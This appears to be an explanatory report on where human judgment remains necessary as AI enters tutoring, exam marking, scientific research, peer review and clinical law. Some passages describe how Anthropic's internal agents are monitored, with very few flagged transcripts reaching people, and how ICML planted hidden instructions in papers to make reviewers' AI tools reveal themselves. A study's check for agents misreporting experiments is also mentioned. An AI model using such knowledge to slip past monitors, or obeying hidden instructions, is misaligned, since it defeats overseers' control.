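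Kestin and colleagues compared an AI tutor with a good class, in which students worked on problems together and the lecturer gave feedback, in a trial published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. The trial covered only two lessons at one very selective university, supervised over Zoom, with tests straight afterwards. It can't show whether students would remember the physics at the end of term, or whether they would use the tutor unsupervised.

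A lot of human judgment also went into the AI tutor before any student used it. Kestin and his colleagues chose the activities, supplied the correct solutions and the feedback they had planned to give in class, and instructed the tutor to reveal one step at a time. The students in Turkey who did worse after practising with plain GPT-4 had none of this. Kestin would use the tutor to introduce topics before class, not to replace classes. That would free "precious class time", as the researchers put it (Harvard Gazette, 2024), for harder problems and group work. He thinks AI is poor at anything that depends on knowing a particular student, such as choosing a metaphor that will make sense to her.

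In surgical training, *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled four small studies with a total of 268 participants and found slightly higher technical skill scores after AI tutoring than after teaching by an expert. The reviewers had low certainty in this result. In an earlier trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, 22 of the 23 students taught by the AI said they would prefer to learn from both AI and an expert.

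A few schools have gone much further. At Alpha School, a private chain in the United States, pupils learn academic subjects from adaptive software for about two hours a day. Adults called guides encourage them and run the rest of the day. The school reports rapid progress, but its pupils come from families who sought it out and can pay high fees, so we can't tell from their scores how much the software contributes. A convincing trial would randomly assign pupils to use the software or not for at least a school year, then test them all without it.

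### What the guidance and the laws require

UNESCO's guidance on generative AI in education (2023) calls for a human-centred approach, and its competency framework for teachers (2024) lists human accountability among the things teachers should understand. England's Department for Education allows teachers to use AI for planning, feedback and low-stakes marking, such as homework quizzes, as long as they check the results. The OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026* warns that pupils may do better work with a chatbot without learning more. All three bodies accept AI assistance and want a person to stay responsible, but none defines how much checking is enough.

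Ofqual is stricter about exams that decide a pupil's future. In January 2026 it called AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" and repeated that its rules don't allow AI as the sole means of awarding marks (Ofqual, 2026). Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes the definition behind this rule, which says an assessor is "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". That definition would rule out using the Texas system for GCSEs, because a person reads as few as a quarter of the answers.

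It is harder to tell what Ofqual would accept. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, describes options ranging from a human second marker for every answer to experts who only monitor the statistics. Williamson leaves open how much human involvement is sufficient, and concedes that thorough review could cancel the savings. She also argues that agreement with human marks is not enough to make AI marking valid, because the marks must reflect what the exam is supposed to test. The bias towards complex sentences, for example, could earn students marks for something the exam is not meant to test.

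Ofqual distinguishes AI from computer marking that follows fixed rules set by human experts, and it does not object to the latter. In a multiple-choice test, for example, experts have judged in advance which answers are right. But the 2020 model also followed fixed rules set by experts, so this distinction would not have protected the student ranked third. The requirement for human judgment in each marking decision is a more useful safeguard for her.

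In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, a membership body for people who use technology in assessment, argues for moving faster. It points out that human markers get tired and drift from the standard, and cites a project in which AI reached over 91 per cent agreement with carefully checked marks and passed cases to people when it was less confident. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that human marking is reliable, but the association gives no details of the disagreements. A small error on every tenth essay would be quite different from a large error on the best essays.

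Two US states require human teachers by law. From January 2026, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0201* bars community college courses from using AI "as the sole source of instruction" in place of a faculty member, but it lets faculty use AI to augment their teaching. An earlier version, recorded in the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1859*, lacked the "sole source" wording and would have barred any use of AI in place of a primary instructor.

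California's 2024 law became narrower in a similar way. An early draft would have allowed AI only as "a peripheral tool", but the amended text, the California Legislature's *CA AB2370* (2024), requires only that the instructor of record be a qualified person. The state extended the principle to other community college staff in 2025. Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed a third law, which covers California State University, according to Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes' Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*. The university is paying OpenAI $13 million a year for a version of ChatGPT for its students and staff.

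| Rule | What a person must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Department for Education, England | Check AI's low-stakes marking | How thoroughly |
| Ofqual | Use judgment in marking decisions | Whether reviewing a sample is enough |
| Illinois | Provide at least some of the instruction | How much |
| California | Hold the post of instructor | What the instructor does in person |

These laws protect teaching jobs more than teachers' judgment. A college could name one qualified instructor for a course of 500 students and let software explain the material, answer questions and mark the essays. That would satisfy California's rule, and Illinois's too if the instructor gave an occasional lecture. Government Technology's *CA to Bar Community Colleges from Replacing Profs With AI* notes that the California bill did not address grading or tutoring. Illinois representative Paul Jacobs opposed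 his state's bill as too vague to work, according to The Center Square's *Banning AI instruction in college could stifle innovation, IL lawmaker says*, and he seems to be right about this. Limiting the number of students per instructor, or requiring instructors to read a share of each student's work, would do more to ensure that a person makes the judgments.

### Does it matter that a person does the judging?

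Teachers' unions argue that teaching is a relationship. Margarita Berta-Ávila, president of the California Faculty Association, which sponsored the university law, says students deserve "real educators who know them, challenge them, and invest in their growth". The union openly says it also has jobs to protect, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. A pupil may work harder on an essay if he knows his teacher will read it, and praise means more from someone who has seen his weaker work and could have withheld it.

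The argument for leaving judgments to teachers is strongest for feedback and for decisions about a pupil's future, where it helps to know the pupil. It is much weaker for public exams. According to Schools Week, England had about 70,000 markers for 15 million scripts in one recent year, and nearly all of them were strangers to the candidates. This is partly deliberate, since a stranger can't favour a pupil she likes.

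An exam candidate needs a person for a different reason, to explain the mark and reconsider it. Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, and that appeals would be "complex and difficult" if AI had been the primary marker (Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026)). Williamson adds that examiners could lose their expertise if they do less marking. That would also make appeals worse, because they depend on people who know what a good answer looks like.

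On the other hand, AI could give feedback to pupils who would otherwise get none. A teacher with 150 pupils who spends ten minutes on each essay needs 25 hours to mark one set. In practice she sets fewer essays, or writes only a grade and one line, and the pupil gets his essay back after he has forgotten what he was trying to say. Software could comment on his draft the same evening, and he could rewrite it before his teacher reads it. She could then spend her ten minutes on his argument instead of his paragraphing.

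The relationship argument compares AI with a conversation this pupil was never going to have. Many students already turn to AI instead of waiting for one. Corsi and colleagues cite a survey in which 88 per cent of UK undergraduates had used generative AI in preparing assessed work. If a school refuses to offer AI feedback, its pupils may get it from a general chatbot, which will write the paragraph for them if they ask.

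The case for AI feedback does not extend to grades, because a wrong grade can keep a pupil out of the advanced class, while a bad comment on a draft wastes only an evening. A model that gives marks within a narrow range is likely to rate one of the best historians in the year as merely good. His teacher could correct that at the end of the year if she has read enough of his essays herself to know how good he is.

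## What must scientists still judge for themselves?

Research has roughly six stages: choosing a question, designing a study, carrying it out, interpreting the results, writing them up and reviewing other people's papers. AI can now take the lead in carrying out a study when the work happens on a computer. It helps with the other five stages, but its mistakes there are harder to notice. Researchers can tell at once that something is wrong when a program crashes, but a dull question or a badly chosen dataset may look fine until an expert reads the paper.

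| Stage | What AI can now do | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Suggest a next step; search a database for anything unusual | Whether the answer would be worth having |
| Designing the study | Propose reasonable hypotheses and experiments | Whether the data could answer the question |
| Carrying it out | Write code, run hundreds of computer experiments and fix most faults | When to abandon an approach |
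| Interpreting results | Find patterns and check statistics | Whether a pattern means what it seems to mean |
| Writing | Draft a complete paper | Whether the claims are clear, fair and properly credited |
| Reviewing | List a paper's weaknesses | Which weaknesses are serious |

### Two questions that AI agents could not answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Human researchers had just submitted the papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data fed to a prediction model are no longer the kind it was built for.

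An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, rented processors, web access and $3,000 to spend on the model for each of two research questions. Researchers who had worked for months on the same questions then graded the resulting papers as conference submissions. The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their results. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their results look better.

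The agents' first ideas were good too, and resembled those the human researchers had started with. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called its conclusion "a huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

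Both agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Across fifteen rounds, their AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Neither started again, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They kept revising partly because the reviews mixed fatal objections with many minor ones, and the agents treated them as about equally important.

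The graders were not neutral, since they knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Two questions are a small sample, and nobody tested what a person could have done in six days. Still, both papers failed clearly. They exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

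A repeat of the second experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in similar ways, so the problem was probably not limited to one model. But the problem may be temporary. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in this kind of research.

Anthropic's own figures suggest that models are getting better at some research decisions. The best model chose a better next step than the human researcher in 51 per cent of comparisons in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to gentic.news's summary of a paper the company published in June 2026. But choosing the next step is easier than recognising that the last three days' work should be discarded, which the agents failed to do.

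### When Anthropic says that Claude "leads"

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, called "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

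Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none of the areas measured had reached AL5.

This is compatible with the two rejected papers. At AL4, a person has decided what is worth doing and can step in when the work goes wrong, whereas the agents at NeurIPS had to notice themselves that their approach was failing. Much of the work of building an AI system also has a measurable goal, such as making a program run faster. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of this work depends on open-ended research.

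The 26 per cent figure is hard to check. Anthropic drew on internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models rated how much of the work AI had done. These records may contain the agent's code but leave out the conversation in which two researchers decided the code was worth writing. A model may also overrate work by a similar model. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), and plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. For now, the rapid rise since February is more informative than the exact percentage, if the company rated both months the same way.

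The definition also doesn't specify how closely the person supervises. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it is taken and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of them. The staff who assign the tasks presumably look at the results too, but an engineer who receives finished work from dozens of agents could end up like the radiologist with sixty draft reports.

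### Who discovered the enzyme system?

A few days after publishing the index, Anthropic announced a discovery in biology that it attributed to Claude, "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 2026). Anthropic had called Claude a tool that "augments, rather than replaces, human scientific judgment" when it described its earlier research partnerships.

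Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, some 950 agents worked for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them down to the 20 most promising. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria, and filed a report for the biologists to review. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

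Earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. Anthropic credits Claude with recognising the repeats and a second, unexplained protein as parts of a larger system. Human scientists then did the laboratory experiments. They don't yet know what the system does, and no journal has published the work.

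Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, claimed that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre had put drafts of his dissertation into his private account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not prove it. He thinks Claude's training may have included information about his research, but finds it more plausible that people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" implies.

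If Mestre's first explanation is right, Anthropic owes him credit and owes its other users an account of what happens to their data. If the second is right, the company exaggerated what Claude did alone. The second has some support, since four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, as Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, points out. They chose the enzyme family, and that choice may have been half the discovery. Coincidence is also possible, because separate groups often reach the same result. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

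Outsiders can't decide between these explanations without the full instructions, the agents' logs and a search of the training data, all of which Anthropic controls. When two human scientists dispute a discovery, an investigator can ask each what they had read and whom they talked to. Claude could answer such questions, but nobody should rely on its answers as evidence of where the idea came from.

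The agent did make one judgment that scientists normally make, that this pattern deserved attention. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London calls that "a real shift" from asking AI to analyse a particular dataset. He adds that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge, and in this case that work has barely begun.

AI can work alone more safely when an experiment will soon show whether it was right. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, with little human help after the first instruction. Overall, more than 20 per cent of the designs worked, although the rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90 per cent. People chose the targets, and because tests identified the failures, nobody had to rely on the models' assessments of their own designs.

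### What a proof checker settles

In mathematics, people can hand over part of the judging itself. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if each family answers one of them, about one in eleven led to a result it considered worth publishing. The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing *Scientific American*, reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt.

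Some of the claims would be major advances, but mathematicians have not confirmed them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among them a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately) and an answer to a problem about operator algebras from the 1940s. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, which left 719.

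About 42 per cent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The writer states the theorem and every definition in Lean, then gives the proof in steps small enough for the computer to test. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. A sign error in a fully formalised proof would make a step fail. Lean is more reliable at checking steps than a tired referee reading a long proof, and a mathematician loses very little by deferring to it on this.

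Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its writer meant. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13, and mathematicians have long tried to prove that there are infinitely many. One way to state this is that for every number *n* there is a prime *p*, larger than *n*, for which *p* + 2 is also prime. Suppose the writer forgets the words "larger than *n*". The statement becomes trivial, because *p* = 3 works for every *n*, and Lean will correctly accept a one-line proof of it. Only a reader who knows what the theorem was supposed to state will notice that the proof leaves the twin prime problem unsolved.

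That reader has much less to check than a traditional referee, since the statement and its definitions may take up a page while the proof runs to a hundred. But someone also has to judge whether the result is new and whether it matters, because a computer can check a proof of an unimportant result as easily as a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

Human referees still need to check the results that have not been formalised. If there is one main result per family, about 216 of the 372 have no formal proof. A mathematician spending only a week on each would need more than four years, and no one person knows all the fields involved. OpenAI has promised to add more Lean proofs, which would reduce this work faster than recruiting referees could.

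OpenAI also consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, an independent panel of mathematicians, which has not endorsed the findings. The panel had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI estimated the computing power but did not publish the prompts or name the model. Other mathematicians can still check the proofs, but without the prompts they can't find out how much the wording contributed, a question Mestre also raised about the enzyme.

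### Why journals do not accept AI as an author

Journals refuse to list an AI model as an author even when it proves a theorem, a contribution that would usually make a mathematician an author. They require authors to answer for the work as well as contribute to it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must contribute substantially, help to write or revise the paper, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. AI may appear to meet the first two conditions, but it can't meet the others because it can't investigate a complaint years later or suffer consequences if the data were false.

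The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, adds a legal reason against listing AI as an author. AI is not a legal entity, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines on generative AI in research also reserve authorship for people, because it implies agency and responsibility. *Nature* and *Science* apply the same rule, but they differ on what authors must disclose and what reviewers may do.

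| Body | AI as author | What authors disclose | AI in peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | No | Whether and how they used AI | Only with the journal's permission, and without breaching confidentiality |
| COPE | No | Which tool they used, and how | Its statement on authorship does not cover this |
| *Nature* | No | Use of language models, except for copy-editing | Reviewers should not upload manuscripts to AI tools, and should declare any AI help |
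| *Science* | No | Use of AI, with details such as the prompts | Reviewers may not use AI to write reviews |
| European Commission | No | Substantial use | Researchers should avoid substantial use |

*Science* has changed its position most. It banned AI-written text in January 2023, then began allowing it later that year if authors disclosed it. The change makes sense, because editors can always hold a named person responsible for a sentence, even though they can seldom prove who wrote it.

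Like a doctor's signature, these rules formally prevent a responsibility gap, but they do not require the author to understand the work. A researcher who submits an AI-generated proof under her own name has agreed to be accountable for it, but if she can't follow the argument, she will be no more use to a puzzled reader than the model. Journals could ask at least one author to confirm that they have checked each main claim and to say how, for instance by reading the proof or running Lean. This would not be a big change, since researchers in large collaborations already divide responsibility for the parts of a paper.

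Listing only people as authors also misleads readers about who did what. A specific disclosure can correct this, but "We used Claude" could refer to correcting grammar or to the 21-hour search that found the enzyme system.

### Reviewers who let AI do the reviewing

Funders and conferences disagree sharply about AI's place in peer review, where scientists judge one another's work. Since 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, has forbidden reviewers to use generative AI to analyse or criticise grant applications. Its main reason is confidentiality, because a reviewer who pastes an application into a chatbot may be giving someone's unpublished ideas to a company. Mestre's complaint shows why scientists worry about this. The reason would not apply to a model that NIH ran on its own computers, so a permanent ban would need a further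 argument about the quality of the reviews.

Machine-learning conferences have more papers than qualified reviewers and have been more willing to experiment. Three of the largest took different approaches for their 2026 meetings.

ICLR let reviewers use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for what they submitted. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, examined about 75,800 of the conference's reviews and classified 21 per cent as entirely written by AI. Detectors make mistakes, and the company benefits from the publicity, but the rate is well above an earlier estimate. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that models had substantially altered between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. The two studies measured different things, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

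ICML divided its reviewers into two groups. One could use language models for limited help, such as understanding a paper or polishing a review, and the other could not use them at all. To catch rule-breakers in the second group, the organisers hid instructions in the papers that would make a model insert particular phrases into its review. They found such phrases in roughly 1 per cent of all reviews and rejected 497 papers submitted by the offenders or their co-authors. This method falsely accuses far fewer people than an AI-text detector does, but it misses anyone who rewrote the model's text or gave the model their own summary instead of the paper. The true rate of rule-breaking was probably higher.

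AAAI gave every paper in its main review round one AI review, clearly labelled and without a score, alongside the human reviews. In the organisers' survey, authors and reviewers found the AI reviews useful and rated them above human reviews on technical accuracy and some other criteria. People still made the decisions, so this is enhancement, and it helps that everyone knows which review came from the AI. But a survey can't show that the conference accepted better papers, and a human reviewer who reads the AI's criticisms first may not look for others.

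Human peer review is inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI review is unlikely to be less consistent, but a single model could do harm by applying the same bias to 20,000 papers, whereas two human committees at least make different mistakes.

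The agents' AI reviewers listed most of the right objections, but one external tool recommended accepting early drafts that the others reviewed unfavourably, and both agents gave its praise too much weight. Experts rejected both final papers, so the experiment cannot show whether the stricter AI reviewers would have recognised a good one. It is reasonable to use AI to point out errors for a person to check, but there is a much weaker case for letting it decide what a field will read.

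### Producing more and understanding less

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argue that AI can make scientists believe they understand more than they do. They describe three illusions. A scientist may think she can explain something because the AI predicts it well. She may think she has considered every hypothesis when she has considered only those that AI can test. Or she may think the AI has no standpoint, although it reflects those of its makers and its data.

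Messeri and Crockett expect the second illusion to narrow the range of questions that scientists as a whole study. If AI makes some questions much easier to answer, researchers will move towards them and away from questions that need fieldwork or long interviews. Messeri and Crockett argue from existing psychological research on how people rely on others' knowledge, and report no new experiment on scientists.

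A later study supports the prediction about breadth. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was about 5 per cent narrower, and papers that built on the same work engaged with each other less.

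The individual figures surely overstate AI's effect, because ambitious researchers with large teams and plenty of data are more likely to adopt it. The narrowing is small, and most of the period was before modern chatbots, when using AI usually meant training a model on a large dataset. Language models could have a different effect, because researchers with very little data, such as a historian with three letters, can use them too.

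Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined papers on three preprint servers for *Scientific production in the era of large language models*. Authors who seemed to have started using these models went on to post about a third more papers on one server and over 50% more on the other two. They also cited a more varied literature, which is the opposite of what Messeri and Crockett would predict. But polished prose was no longer a sign of quality. Among papers apparently written with a model's help, those with more complex writing were less likely to be published. Reviewers who rely on fluency to identify careful work will now often be wrong.

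Neither study measured whether scientists understood their subjects less, so the central claim remains largely untested. The best related evidence comes from the Turkish school experiment, where students learned less with a plain chatbot without realising it. Scientists have more training and more reason to be careful, but they could lose skill by relying on AI, as doctors may. An experiment on scientists would be simple enough to run. Participants could analyse a dataset with or without AI, rate how well they understood the result, and explain it to a specialist who did not know which group they were in.

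The problem is clearest in mathematics, where a formal proof can make it certain that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why, which is what many mathematicians most want to know. OpenAI has said it will fund workshops on understanding the major results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The model that produced the manuscripts needed computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro for an average result, but workshop participants may need months to understand each major one.

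## How does the law tell a human decision from a machine's?

A regulator who wanted to know whether the radiologist or the software diagnosed those sixty patients could ask what the software's maker designed it to do or whether the radiologist opened the images. The regulator could also examine the radiologist's working conditions, including her time, training and freedom to disagree. Laws differ in which of these factors count, so the same sixty approvals can be lawful under one law and unlawful under another.

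### Software that a doctor can check

US law on medical devices looks mainly at the software. Clinical decision support is software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some of it from regulation by the FDA, provided that it meets four criteria:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, or a signal from a diagnostic test or sensor.
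2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations, which rules out software that advises patients directly.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she is not meant to rely primarily on it.

The lung-scan software fails the first criterion, so it is a medical device no matter how carefully the radiologist reads the scan. A program that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's record could be exempt, but only if it meets the fourth criterion. The FDA expects the maker to explain in plain language what information the program uses, how it reaches a recommendation and how well it performed in testing.

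In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*. Under the 2022 version, a program that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally lost its exemption from device rules. The FDA now does not intend to enforce those rules against such a program if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. This is sensible, since adding poor options would not make a doctor think harder, although a single answer is also the easiest kind to approve without reading.

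In its guidance, the FDA says it expects automation bias to be worse in an emergency, when a doctor has no time to consider other information. It therefore still regulates software for urgent decisions, such as software that warns of a possible stroke.

However, the FDA considers how urgent the patient's condition is, not how rushed the doctor is. It judges a program by its maker's intended use, so the antibiotic program stays exempt even in a clinic that gives its doctors ten seconds for each suggestion. The exemption is also based on the assumption that doctors who can see a program's reasons will use them to catch its mistakes, although experiments have found little benefit from explanations.

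### How California rewrote its test

California's legislature began with a much broader rule and rewrote it several times in 2026. Assembly Bill 1979, by Assembly Member Mia Bonta, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices. According to the Assembly Committee on Health's *AB 1979* (2026), the bill's sponsor, the California Nurses Association, called the human-in-the-loop model a "false promise", arguing that AI makes the real decision and the clinician only signs off. The association asked for a "human in command" who makes the decision. National Nurses United, the national union, argued that AI in licensed clinical work blurs the line between assistance and substitution.

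The March draft barred AI from "any activity requiring the use of professional judgment", including assessing patients and handing them over to another clinician. A radiologist could not have used AI even to check a reading she had already recorded. The California Medical Association objected that the ban covered tools that doctors supervise and that do not replace their judgment. The wording did cover such tools, and the committee narrowed it.

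From 9 April the bill barred only AI that would "replace" professional judgment, which is the distinction between enhancement and replacement in almost the same words. The distinction was hard to apply because the bill never defined professional judgment, as the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) pointed out. Staff of the board, which regulates therapists, feared that cautious practitioners would give up useful tools. A less cautious hospital could have pointed to the radiologist's signature and said that she had judged every case.

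Two weeks later, legislators replaced this ban with two duties, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1979* (2026). A hospital had to ensure that no clinical decision was "based solely" on AI output, and that a licensed professional exercised independent judgment when approving a decision based on that output. The first duty would have been easy to evade, because a decision based on an AI draft and a glance at the patient's age is not based solely on the draft. The second would have been much harder to evade, because a radiologist who never opened the images had not exercised judgment, and the hospital's computer logs would record that the images were never opened.

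Under this version, each violation could also have brought a civil penalty of up to $2,500, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). If each report the radiologist left unread in those ten minutes counted as a violation, her hospital could have owed up to $150,000.

Farouk (2026), in *AB 1979 (Bonta)*, presented the California Hospital Association's case against the bill to the Assembly. He called the duty to "ensure" unenforceable because it would make the hospital legally responsible for something only the individual clinician can do, which he described as an "accountability mismatch". Although a hospital cannot make a doctor think, it can be responsible for how many reports it requires her to approve in an hour.

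The later changes moved the test towards what a hospital can control. After the June changes, the professional no longer had to exercise judgment, only to retain "the ability to exercise" it, according to the digests in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). In July, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, legislators deleted the rule about decisions based solely on AI and required hospitals only to take reasonable steps. They also added a ban on AI independently performing any clinical function that legally requires a licence. The California Hospital Association became neutral on the bill, according to its *Bill Tracker* (2026).

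Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026).

| Wording | The radiologist approves sixty drafts unread | She reads each scan, then checks the draft |
|---|---|---|
| March: no AI for any activity requiring professional judgment | Unlawful | Unlawful |
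| 9 April: no AI that replaces professional judgment | Unlawful, unless her signature counts as a judgment | Lawful |
| 23 April: no decision based solely on AI; a professional exercises judgment when approving | Unlawful, mainly because she exercised no judgment | Lawful |
| Signed law: reasonable steps so that she retains the ability to judge; no AI performing licensed functions independently | Depends largely on why she did not read them | Lawful |

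Under the signed law, a hospital that demands sixty approvals in ten minutes has arguably taken away the radiologist's ability to judge. If it gives her a whole day and she still approves them without reading them, it has probably met its duty, because she had the ability and didn't use it. She would then be responsible for those approvals, since California doctors must meet the ordinary standard of care whether or not they use AI. This division of responsibility is fairer than blaming whoever approved the results. But it would allow batch approval to continue where doctors fall into the habit without pressure from the hospital, which automation bias makes likely.

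The ban on AI acting independently applies most clearly when no doctor sees an output before it takes effect. The Medical Board of California notes that only a licensed natural person may practise medicine in the state, which includes diagnosing and treating. A California clinic therefore could not let AI renew prescriptions as Doctronic may do in the later phases of its Utah pilot. Utah had to suspend some of its own rules to allow that pilot. It is less clear whether software still diagnoses independently if a doctor approves its diagnosis with one click. The nurses would presumably say it does, but no court has yet had to rule on the question.

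The full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) also covers AI that aids decisions about the "timing of care". This should include software that ranks waiting scans by urgency, so a hospital would have to ensure that someone with a licence can still judge the ranking. A simple way to do that would be to let radiologists see the whole queue and move a patient up.

The law's enforcement provisions are weak relative to the duties it imposes. The July text would have let the state penalise hospitals and clinics under their licensing laws. The signed law omits this and names only medical boards' authority over physicians and injunctions against unlicensed practice. Other legal remedies remain, so a hospital that sets an impossible quota could still face legal action, but the law does not specify who should bring it.

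### The protection that California did not enact

A doctor's ability to disagree with an AI is worth little if her employer punishes her for it. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the spring version of a companion bill, AB 2575, barred employers from retaliating against a worker solely for overriding an AI output or relying on one. It left the worker's duty to meet the standard of care unchanged.

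The bill would also have helped the radiologist in court. California already stops defendants from arguing that AI caused the harm autonomously (CalMatters, 2026). AB 2575 would have stopped developers and hospitals from arguing that they weren't liable because a clinician had failed to override the AI. Without that rule, the company that sold the lung-scan software can still try to shift the whole loss to the radiologist who missed the software's error, a legal example of what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

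A spokesman for the California Hospital Association told Capitol Weekly that the bill would shield clinicians from remedial action if they overrode the AI and harmed a patient. The bill's author, Liz Ortega, replied that clinicians would still have to follow the standard of care. Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979, according to the association. Regulators could still decide that a hospital that counts overrides against its doctors has not taken reasonable steps to preserve their judgment. That would be the natural reading, but relying on it would be risky for a doctor.

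### When a score is already the decision

European data protection law regulates the decision itself, in any field. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that another law authorises. Even then, the organisation must protect people's interests, usually by letting them obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The limits are tighter for health data.

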